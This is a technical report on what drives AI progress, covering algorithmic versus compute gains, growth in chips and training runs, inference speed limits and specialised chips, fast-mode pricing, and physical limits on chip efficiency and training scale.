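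Computers that doubled in efficiency every two years, as Moore's law describes, would have improved 32-fold over ten years, more than the possible 20-fold saving from algorithms at 10^16 FLOP. Hardware therefore contributed more than algorithms for small users of AI, while algorithms seemed to contribute far more for the largest companies.

When the value of an algorithm depends on scale, hardware no longer has a unique share of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme model:

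C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms now help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both rise from 1 to 100, so that C rises from 1 to 10,000. If T rises first, C goes from 1 to 100, and the new algorithms then add another factor of 100, so hardware gets half the credit. If A rises first, C stays at 1, because the smaller of 100 and 1 is 1. The later rise in T then takes C from 1 to 10,000, so hardware gets all the credit.

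The estimated split between compute and algorithms also depends on which came first for language models, though less dramatically. Training compute grew about 1.3-million-fold between a run of 10^16 FLOP and a typical leading run of 2023. If the compute came first, it would account for about 63% of the combined gain. If the algorithms came first, they would reduce the compute needed for the small run by only a factor of 20, and compute would account for about 87% of the gain.

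Neither order is more correct, so a common compromise is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order. It would give hardware 75% in the extreme model. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* used Shapley values for image recognition and attributed 30–55% of the gains to compute, 25–70% to algorithms and 10–30% to data. Averaging produces a single answer but hides how much the causes depend on one another.

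The measured speed of algorithmic progress can depend on which older design is used for comparison. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that this design needs half as much compute as an ordinary Transformer at any scale. If a company trained a bigger mixture-of-experts model every year without changing the design, its algorithmic advantage over LSTMs would grow by 63% a year, while its advantage over ordinary Transformers would stay at a factor of two. A forecaster who extended the LSTM trend could therefore predict years of algorithmic progress even if nobody invented a better algorithm.

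### The newest estimates and why they disagree

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress are very close. *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the compute needed every six months. A third estimate, based on the falling prices of open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware, was about threefold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure is a guess and another comes from prices instead of training compute.

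Other recent estimates are higher. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, collects studies with central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. One study has an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. The essay's author, who worked on the original language-model study, now guesses about 10-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

The ranges are so wide partly because companies often keep their training compute secret and most tests become too easy before they can show a long trend. Small samples can produce absurd results. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. If this happened every month, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, in a year.

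The statistical models add their own errors. The language-model study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date. The developers with the most compute may also have the best methods, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that the true rate could be as low as a ninth of the study's estimate. The studies also differ in what they cover, as the highest guesses include some of the gains from training after the first stage, which the original study left out.

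Comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute is more informative. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the difference corresponds to a 2- to 5-fold improvement a year, though this comparison covers only one pair of models on one test.

Better data may explain much of the efficiency growth that researchers have attributed to algorithms. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier, but the two designs don't look different enough to account for that. Meanwhile, developers have filtered their data much more carefully and trained small models on the output of large ones. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. However,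 the larger model had to be trained first, and most studies don't count that compute.

Data and scale-dependent algorithms are both plausible explanations, but the evidence for each is incomplete. The LSTM experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used models with at most 20.5 million parameters, and the paper's results for 2023 extend them by about five orders of magnitude in compute. According to the newsletter essay, capabilities have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than algorithms that need ever larger training runs.

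### Better chips, more chips and longer runs

Compute is easier to measure than algorithmic quality, but growth in compute is not the same as progress in hardware. A company can increase the total by using faster chips, buying more chips or leaving them running for longer. Epoch AI estimated each contribution from leading training runs since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Likely range | Share of the growth in compute |
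|---|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | About a quarter |
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | About two-fifths |
| Longer runs | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | About a third |

Overall, training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year. The three rates multiply to only about 3.6, because the data for each are missing for different models. Companies may also have used more of their chips' capacity, but Epoch had figures on this for only 22 models and left it out.

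About three-quarters of the growth therefore came from more chips and longer runs. In a related analysis going back to 2010, Epoch AI also found that most of the growth in training compute came from higher spending.

Longer training runs will probably soon contribute less to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI expects runs longer than about nine months to be uneconomical, and leading laboratories will reach that length around 2027 if its trend continues. If run length then stopped growing and the other two sources kept growing at their past rates, training compute would rise about 2.4-fold a year.

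*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 systems that were among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers when they began operating between 2019 and 2025. Peak performance grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold. This growth in performance per chip is faster than Epoch's estimate of 1.41-fold, but Epoch's estimate also rises to about 1.6 when its data start in 2017, and the largest supercomputers tend to use the newest chips.

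By this count, better chips supplied half of the growth. Measured by cost, higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth and better value for about 30%, because the hardware cost of the leading systems rose 1.9-fold a year while performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold. The two results are consistent because newer chips were more expensive as well as faster. Spending per chip, including the equipment around it, rose by nearly 20% a year.

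Summit, a US government machine that was the leading AI supercomputer in 2019, had 27,648 AI chips and cost about $200 million. By March 2025, xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and more than 50 times Summit's performance. Each chip was at least seven times as fast as Summit's, but the whole machine cost about 35 times as much. Government buyers often get larger discounts, which makes Colossus look like worse value than it was. Pilz and colleagues had to estimate many of the costs, and their data set covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

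According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. By the logarithmic method, the larger number of chips accounts for about 72% of that increase.

Combining these rates with the estimates for algorithms gives a rough idea of how much of the growth in effective compute came from faster chips. The table uses assumed growth rates of 4.17-fold a year for training compute and 1.41-fold a year for chip speed.

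| Source for the rate of algorithmic progress | Rate per year | Share from all training compute | Share from faster chips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 66% | 16% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 57% | 14% |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10-fold | 38% | 9% |

Faster chips alone are estimated to account for between a tenth and a sixth of the growth. The estimate combines sources that cover different periods, and it counts each cause separately even though some algorithms helped only once more compute was available.

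### How hardware helps researchers find algorithms

Brundage credited better hardware with making extra experiments possible, and those experiments lead to new algorithms. Counting those algorithms purely as software progress will therefore understate hardware's contribution.

The size of each experiment matters as well as the number. According to Epoch's newsletter, researchers at leading laboratories report that many ideas look good in small models but fail in large ones. Conversely, training a model to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became important for much larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* says that an algorithm could make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory without much compute might test such an algorithm only on small models and discard it.

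Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025, the largest industrial supercomputers consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required. Companies could use the extra capacity for experiments, but they also used their machines to serve customers, and the comparison doesn't show how they divided the time.

Software can also make hardware more useful. Brundage gives the example of DistBelief, a 2012 system that let researchers train one neural network on a large cluster of computers. Without such systems, a company could have bought thousands of chips and been unable to use them together on one model, so some of the credit given to more chips belongs to the engineers who made them work together.

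Growing compute may also have influenced which algorithms researchers looked for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large training runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute had grown more slowly, they might have put more effort into methods that work well on small machines. The poor record of algorithms at small scale would then be partly due to researchers' lack of interest in improving them there.

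This makes it hard to say how much less progress there would have been with less hardware. If training compute had grown by about 3.5 orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023 instead of 7, and algorithms had still improved 22,000-fold, the combined growth in orders of magnitude would have been about 31% smaller. In the extreme model where C = min(A, T) · T and algorithms are always ahead of the compute needed to use them, it would have been 50% smaller.

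Fewer experiments would have increased the loss, while a shift towards algorithms for small machines would have reduced it. The result also depends on what caused the slower growth. If chips had improved more slowly, companies could have partly compensated by buying more of them, but their products might also have been less impressive and attracted less investment.

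## Deployed chips: how fast AI models run and what slows them

Loosemore and Goertzel used the speed gap between neurons and electronic circuits to estimate how fast a machine might think. Engineers can use a chip's specifications to calculate how fast today's language models run, and can check the result against services in everyday use. The models run far slower than one would expect from the chip's clock rate.

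### Why the clock rate misleads

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) introduced in 2022, has a clock that ticks about 1.8 billion times a second. The chip is nine million times as fast as a neuron that fires 200 times a second, if we naively compare clock ticks with firings.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, explains why a chip's clock speed doesn't measure how fast an AI model runs. On the A100, the H100's predecessor, fetching data from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 ticks of the clock, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks. One large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.

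A model must do many of these multiplications one after another, because each layer needs the output of the previous layer. The post assumes a model with 100 layers and two multiplications per layer. At 100 microseconds each, the 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds per token, so the model can generate 50 tokens per second.

That figure is not a hard limit, because a company can shorten the steps by using its chips less efficiently. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens per second. Some services now run even faster, but the number of sequential steps is still a much better guide to a model's speed than the chip's clock speed.

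### The ceiling for one stream

When a model serves a single user, reading the weights usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. If the active weights take up W bytes and the memory bandwidth is B bytes per second, the chip needs at least W/B seconds to fetch them again for each token, so

tokens per second ≈ B / W

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so at one byte each, W is 49 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, can move 8 terabytes (8,000 gigabytes) per second, so the ceiling is 8,000/49, or about 160 tokens per second. The older H100 moves 3.3 terabytes per second, which gives a ceiling of 67 tokens per second. Nvidia announced a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second for Rubin, the B200's successor, which would raise the ceiling to about 450.

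Arithmetic takes up little of the time needed to generate each token. An H100 can do 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second, so V4-Pro's 10^11 FLOP per token take 0.05 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 15 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be busy about 0.3% of the time.

Real chips fall short of their rated bandwidth. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, assumes that an H100 sustains 75% of it. For each new token, the chip must also read the KV cache as well as the weights. Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, an open model with 244 gigabytes of weights. With 100,000 tokens in the context window, the cache adds another 36 gigabytes.

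Software can partly avoid the ceiling. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so it reads its weights once for the whole group. A rule for accepting or replacing drafted tokens gives every text the same probability as if the large model had written it alone. If the large model has an 80% chance of accepting each token, a five-token draft yields about 3.4 tokens per pass on average. Erdil estimates that this makes Meta's Llama 3 70B about 66% faster and the larger Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast at the same cost. The gain is mixed because the method of running the model changes.

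### Splitting a model across chips

V4-Pro's full set of 1.6 trillion parameters would not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100. Companies therefore divide large models among many chips, which also makes the models run faster. Ten chips that each hold a tenth of every matrix can read the weights in a tenth of the time one chip would take.

But each chip then has only part of each result, and the chips must exchange data before the next step. Erdil's simplest formula for the time per token is

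2Lrt(√n − 1) + W/(nB)

Here L is the number of layers, r is the number of exchanges per layer (usually four), t is the delay between neighbouring chips (about one microsecond) and n is the number of chips. The square root appears because the chips form a grid and each exchange involves only one row or column. Adding chips shortens the reading time but lengthens the exchanges.

The formula gives these results for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 140 gigabytes of weights, on H100s:

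| Chips | Reading weights (milliseconds) | Exchanging data (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 47 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

The AI model runs fastest on 26 chips, and using 100 would slow it down. With 26, the chips spend over 60% of the time exchanging data, so doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20% in Erdil's model.

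The formula understates delays. In his fuller model, Erdil allows 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange and 4 microseconds to start each calculation. Llama 3 70B needs 320 of each per token, which adds up to about 3.5 milliseconds. Without speculative decoding, it would therefore generate fewer than 290 tokens per second even with infinitely fast memory.

These estimates are reasonably close to what services achieved. In April 2024, Artificial Analysis listed top speeds on Nvidia chips of about 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B and 150 for Llama 3 70B. The simple formula gives maximums of 966 and 234, but companies have little reason to run at the maximum when it costs more. Erdil also found that the best speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a model's size. A model with 100 times as many parameters runs about a tenth as fast, so building larger models can cancel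 the speed gains from better chips.

### One fast user or many slower ones

Once a chip has fetched a weight, it can use it for a whole group of users' requests, called a *batch*, at once. An H100 can do about 300 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Each 16-bit weight is two bytes and needs two operations per user, so about 300 users can share each read before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) concludes that, up to this point, the cost per token is inversely proportional to batch size.

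The saving is smaller in practice. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test of medical language models in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut costs by a factor of 2.6 instead of 6. Each user adds a separate KV cache to read and more data for the chips to exchange.

Models like V4-Pro, which use different parameters for different tokens, also save less. Suppose each token uses one in 32 of the model's blocks of weights, chosen at random. The chips can skip 97% of the blocks for a single user's token, but only (31/32)^100, or 4%, for a batch of 100. With that batch they must read almost the whole model at every step, so the ceiling of 160 tokens per second applies to one stream.

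Erdil's results for DeepSeek-V3, assuming H100s that rent for $2 an hour, show how expensive speed for one user can be:

| | Fastest possible | Efficient for a typical buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each user | 215 | 116 |
| Users served at once | 1 | 247 |
| Chips | 14 | 54 |
| Cost per million tokens | About $36 | $1.10 |

The $36 follows from his figures for speed and chips. Raising the speed by 85% makes each token about 33 times as expensive. At the efficient setting, the 54 chips produce nearly 29,000 tokens per second in total across many parallel copies, but no single chain of reasoning runs faster than 116 tokens per second.

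### The memory wall

Chip designers have increased arithmetic speed faster than the speed at which data can reach the arithmetic units. Engineers call this growing gap the *memory wall*. Nvidia's specifications for four generations of AI chips show how it developed:

| Chip (year announced) | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Links to nearby chips (terabytes per second) |
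|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 0.9 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8 | 1.8 |

Over these seven years, arithmetic speed grew about 51% a year, memory bandwidth 37% and link speed 29%. The number of operations a chip could do for each byte it read doubled, from about 140 to 280. All of that increase came by 2022, because the B200's memory bandwidth roughly kept pace with its 16-bit arithmetic. The gap has since widened at lower precision. When Nvidia presented Rubin in January 2026, it claimed five times the B200's four-bit inference speed, but only 2.8 times the memory bandwidth and twice the link speed.

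By Erdil's calculations, the earlier generations of new chips did much more to lower the cost of running copies of a fixed model than to speed up each copy. With eight-bit weights, the top speed of Llama 3 70B rises from 105 tokens per second on V100s to 132 on A100s and 152 on H100s, a gain of 45% from chips with about eight times the arithmetic speed. The number of chips needed to reach the top speed falls from 102 to 24. At a fixed cost per token, he found that each generation raised speed by about 25% and halved the number of chips needed.

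Long texts make the memory wall worse, because a chip can read the weights once for many users but must read each user's KV cache separately. Many models save memory by letting several parts of the attention calculation share the same stored data. If eight parts share it, the chip does only about eight operations for each byte it reads from a 16-bit cache. A chip that can do 300 operations per byte then uses less than 3% of its arithmetic capacity while computing attention, however many users it serves.

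Designers can ease this bottleneck by changing the model. DeepSeek-V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token of text, compared with about 360 for Mistral Large 2. Its method needs more arithmetic, but the chips have spare capacity for that. As with V4's redesign, the gain comes from a better algorithm.

### The same model on faster chips

A more direct solution is to keep the weights on the processor itself. On-chip memory is much faster than the separate memory that GPUs use, but it takes up far more space per byte. Groq builds small chips with about 230 megabytes of this memory each and links many of them together. Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer. According to Willison (2024), it is 57 times the size of an H100 and has 44 gigabytes of memory. Taalas, a Canadian start-up, builds the weights of one model into the circuits of its HC1 chip.

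All three have run Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, so it is the best available example of one model running on very different machines. The GPU figure is for Llama 3 8B, its predecessor of the same size.

| Hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | About 400 | Artificial Analysis, 2024, cited by Erdil |
| Groq | About 600 | The Kaitchup |
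| Cerebras | About 2,000 | The Kaitchup |
| Taalas HC1 | About 17,000 | Taalas |

The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* is a newsletter article by a contractor for Taalas. Taalas's comparison chart credits the Groq and Cerebras speeds to Artificial Analysis, but Taalas measured the Nvidia chips and HC1 itself. Willison saw 1,833 tokens per second in Cerebras's public demonstration in 2024, which supports the chart's Cerebras figure. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* attributes the figure of 17,000 tokens per second for HC1 to Taalas. Anyone can try HC1 in a public chat demonstration, so a large exaggeration would be easy to notice, but the demonstration does not replace an independent benchmark.

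Groq's results also support Erdil's point about delays. Its chips have up to 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an H100, yet Erdil found that Groq was generally only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia service. His formula predicts a speedup of about 2.9 times, because speed rises with roughly the cube root of bandwidth.

HC1 avoids most of the reading of weights that a conventional chip has to do. Llama 3.1 8B's weights take up between 3 and 6 gigabytes in three-bit and six-bit formats. A conventional chip would need a bandwidth of 50 to 100 terabytes per second to read them 17,000 times a second.

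An engineer who works on AI chips had proposed something similar in the comments on the forum post about clock speeds. The engineer estimated that a model with a separate circuit for every weight could run about a million times as fast as a brain whose neurons take 1,000 steps per second. HC1 passes through Llama's 32 layers 17,000 times a second, or about 540,000 layers per second. That is 540 times the engineer's figure for the brain, although a layer and a neural step do very different amounts of work.

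Model size is the main limit on all three designs. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro would fill about 7,000 Groq chips or 37 Cerebras wafers. At HC1's density, it would take 200 Taalas chips. Splitting a model across chips also brings back the delay between them. In 2024, Cerebras advertised 1,800 tokens per second for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but 450 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Taalas has simulated a set of chips running DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, at about 12,000 tokens per second. This simulated speed is less certain than the demonstrated one because it depends on many chips working together.

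HC1 is also hard to update because its main weights are permanent, whereas a GPU can load a different model at any time. Customers can still change the size of HC1's context window and add small sets of trained weights. Bajic, who runs Taalas, writes in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the company can turn a new model into hardware in two months.

HC1 is not a clean hardware substitution either, because Taalas also reduced the model's weights to three and six bits. Bajic concedes that this lowers quality compared with GPUs, and The Kaitchup describes the effect as clear. Running the same reduced weights on a GPU would isolate the hardware's effect on speed, and scoring the original and reduced weights would show how much ability the compression removed. Taalas says its next generation will use a standard four-bit format, which should reduce the loss.

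Faster output does not always cost more on specialised chips. According to The Kaitchup, Cerebras charged 10 cents per million tokens for Llama 3.1 8B in February 2026, while HC1 comes to about 0.75 cents. The fastest Nvidia service in Erdil's data charged 20 cents in 2024. HC1 is a new product with a single small model, so its figure may not predict what a leading model would cost.

Large chipmakers have spent billions of dollars on this technology. IT Masters Mag's *AMD adquiere Taalas para reforzar sus chips de inferencia AI* reports that Nvidia spent $20 billion on assets from Groq. Nvidia unveiled a system using Groq's technology in March 2026, according to Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities*. AMD has since completed its purchase of Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian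 news report. AMD plans to use Taalas's fixed-model chips alongside its GPUs and has not said when products will appear.

Gwern argues in *LLMs can be faster* that demonstrations like these help people imagine a very fast intelligence as opposed to a very clever one. HC1 fits that description because it writes far faster than anyone can read but runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The published comparisons include its speed but not its score on a task with a deadline. Llama 3.1 8B is also a poor candidate for such a test because its developers did not train it to use long reasoning.

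### What buyers pay for speed alone

The makers of leading models now sell speed as a separate product. Anthropic's developer page *Fast mode* describes an option that runs the same model with up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, which the company says does not change the model's intelligence. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes the same speed-up for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Stated speed-up | Output price per million tokens, standard → fast | Price multiple |
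|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | $25 → $150 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.5 | $25 → $50 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to 2.5 | — | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | $50 → $100 | 2 |

The Opus 4.6 prices, which apply to inputs of up to 200,000 tokens, come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* gives the later Opus prices, and Appwrite's *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 pricing and adds Fast mode to the API* gives the multiple for Sol. Astra's standard price comes from CloudZero's *GPT-6 pricing*, and its fast price comes from a reseller's listing, Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)*.

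The extra charge for the same speed-up therefore fell from 500% to 100% between two versions of Opus. Cheaper hardware, better software or competition could each explain the drop. Anthropic attributes the speed to a "faster inference configuration" and gives no details. The company may be serving fewer users at once on the same chips, as in Erdil's trade-off, so fast modes show the price of speed but don't necessarily reflect new hardware.

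Erdil offers a way to interpret the prices by assuming that a buyer values a token in proportion to its speed raised to the power α. Fast mode is worth buying if 2.5^α is greater than the price multiple. At six times the price, α must be at least about 2, so doubling the speed makes a token about four times as valuable. At twice the price, an α of about 0.76 is enough. Erdil found that a value of about 3 best matched the speeds that companies chose to offer in 2024. But price lists don't show how many customers pay for fast mode, so they give only the threshold, not the typical buyer's α.

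Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for Claude Code, its programming tool, recommends the faster service mainly when a person is waiting, such as during live debugging or rapid changes to code. It suggests standard speed for long autonomous tasks. CloudZero reports that OpenAI halves Astra's standard price for work that can wait, so a million output tokens can cost $25 or $100 depending on how soon the buyer needs them.

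Anthropic claims the model's intelligence is unchanged, but a buyer with a deadline could use the extra speed to have the model reason for longer in the same time. On a test where each tenfold increase in tokens adds 10 points, 2.5 times as many tokens would add about 4 points.

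## Physical limits on better and more numerous chips

Taalas's HC1 runs a small model about 40 times as fast as the quickest GPU service did in 2024, so chip designers had not run out of room to improve. Physics does set limits, though. A data centre's computing rate is

operations per second = power × operations per joule

where power is in watts and a joule is the energy that a one-watt device uses in a second. Better chips do more operations per joule, and more chips need more power. A separate limit applies when chips have to work together on one task, because data takes time to travel between them.

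### The least energy an operation can use

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

k T ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

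Ordinary arithmetic erases information. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 12 can't tell whether they were 5 and 7 or 4 and 8. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, use this loss to derive a limit on operations per joule from Landauer's limit. An operation that combines two eight-bit numbers into one erases at least eight bits. They allow a little more for intermediate steps and round the total to 10 erasures, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. They estimate that today's chips perform about 10^13, so the limit is about three million times higher.

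They call the work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. The starting point is also approximate. Nvidia's H100 does 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or about 3 × 10^12 per joule. At that efficiency, the limit would be seven orders of magnitude away.

### How far present chip technology could go

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a way of building circuits from silicon transistors. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient such chips could become. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

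energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, and N is both the number of transistors that switch and the number of wires that charge. C is a wire's capacitance per metre (the charge each metre holds per volt), L is the average wire length, and V is the supply voltage. Nobody knows how low these values can go, so Ho and colleagues gave each a range and drew random combinations.

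| Assumption | Range for an ideal chip | How much the range matters |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors and wires per operation | 30–3,000 | 100-fold, for both kinds of energy |
| Supply voltage | 0.1–0.6 volts | 36-fold, for wires only |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules | 33-fold, for transistors only |
| Average wire length | 12.5–190 nanometres | 15-fold, for wires only |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 farads | 10-fold, for wires only |

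The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12, which leaves room for about a 207-fold improvement. The range within one standard deviation is about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Chips newer than the H100 have presumably achieved some of this improvement already.

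The number of transistors per operation affects energy use most. A bare four-bit multiplier needs about 300, and perhaps a tenth of them switch at a time. A practical chip also needs control circuits, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 has about ten times as many transistors as its multipliers alone would need. Voltage has the next largest effect because switching energy rises with its square. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but its "on" current would then be only about four times its "off" current, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the energy saving. Temperature has little effect, since going from 0 to 100 °C raises Landauer's minimum by little more than a third.

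The estimate is optimistic about memory because it counts only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. By Ho and colleagues' own figures, reading one bit from separate memory takes about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a 16-bit operation takes 0.15 picojoules. Reading a single 16-bit weight therefore takes as much energy as more than 500 operations. A chip can approach the ceiling only if it uses each weight many times after fetching it, which a chip serving one user at high speed can't do.

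In eight-bit operations, the CMOS ceiling is still about 25,000 times below Landauer's limit. Taking the middle of each range, a factor of about 60 comes from the extra energy per switch, which is needed because a transistor with barely enough energy to hold a bit would often lose it. Another factor of 120 comes from switching far more transistors than the minimum number of erasures, and the wires add a factor of roughly four.

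### Ways around Landauer's limit

*Reversible computing* would avoid the limit by keeping enough information to work backwards from every result. If a machine stores the 5 along with the 12, it can recover the 7, so it has erased nothing. The machine must either store its intermediate results or use extra steps to undo them.

A reversible chip must also recover the energy held in each transistor, which today's chips lose as heat every time the transistor switches. Circuits that recover this energy waste less of it when they switch more slowly, so they would suit a company that wanted to run many copies in parallel on a fixed power supply, but not one that wanted the highest serial speed. Ho and colleagues left out reversible designs because engineers would have to redesign chips substantially. Davidson and colleagues say such designs could conceivably exceed the limit they give, but don't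 estimate by how much.

Cooling the chips doesn't help on Earth. At 3 kelvins, erasing a bit would take a hundredth of the energy it takes at 300. But even a perfect refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvins would need 99 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, which cancels the saving exactly.

### Distance and delay

No signal can travel faster than light, and light travels only 16 centimetres in one tick of the H100's clock. If the clock ran a thousand times as fast, light would travel only 0.16 millimetres per tick, while the chip is nearly 30 millimetres across. A faster clock could therefore provide Loosemore and Goertzel's thousandfold speed-up only if the parts that must respond to one another within a tick also became much smaller.

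Signals take longer to cross larger machines. A thousand times as many chips, packed equally densely, would fill a cube ten times as wide or a single-storey building about 32 times as wide. Light takes a microsecond to travel 300 metres, which is more than 1,800 H100 clock cycles.

The delay matters only when one part has to wait for another. Copies of a model that answer separate questions can be on different continents. Even training can tolerate some distance, because groups of chips can process different data and combine their results only occasionally. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites is technically feasible. A signal would take about 24 milliseconds to travel the full 4,800 kilometres of the fibre network, so the sites would lose little time if they exchanged results every few seconds.

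### How large one training run can get

A training run is a long series of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of tokens, calculate how to adjust the weights, and apply the adjustment. The next step can't start until the weights have been updated. The layers within a step also run in order, so adding chips can't remove all the waiting.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a run could get before these delays stopped it. Suppose a model has N parameters and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute well. With B tokens in each batch, it needs 20N/B steps. Each step passes forwards and backwards through L layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer each way, so it takes 4L operations in sequence. If each takes at least t seconds and the whole run must finish in T seconds, then

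N ≤ T × B / (80 × L × t)

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through an example with a three-month run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds. About half of the delay is the shortest time a chip needs for a matrix multiplication, and the rest is communication. The largest model that could be trained under these conditions has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP to train. No number of these chips could finish a larger run in time. Because training compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, cutting the delay to a tenth would raise the compute limit a hundredfold. But delay has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware.

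Training becomes inefficient long before it becomes impossible. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs on H100s and looked for the size at which the chips fell below 80% of the utilisation that one chip can sustain alone. These results are for models that use all their parameters for every token:

| Hardware | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s with their normal connections | 2 × 10^28 |
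| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10^29 |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |

One improvement alone raises the limit 5-fold and the other 20-fold, but together they raise it 2,500-fold. The older A100 had a slightly higher limit than the H100, at 3 × 10^28, because Nvidia increased the H100's arithmetic speed more than its ability to move data.

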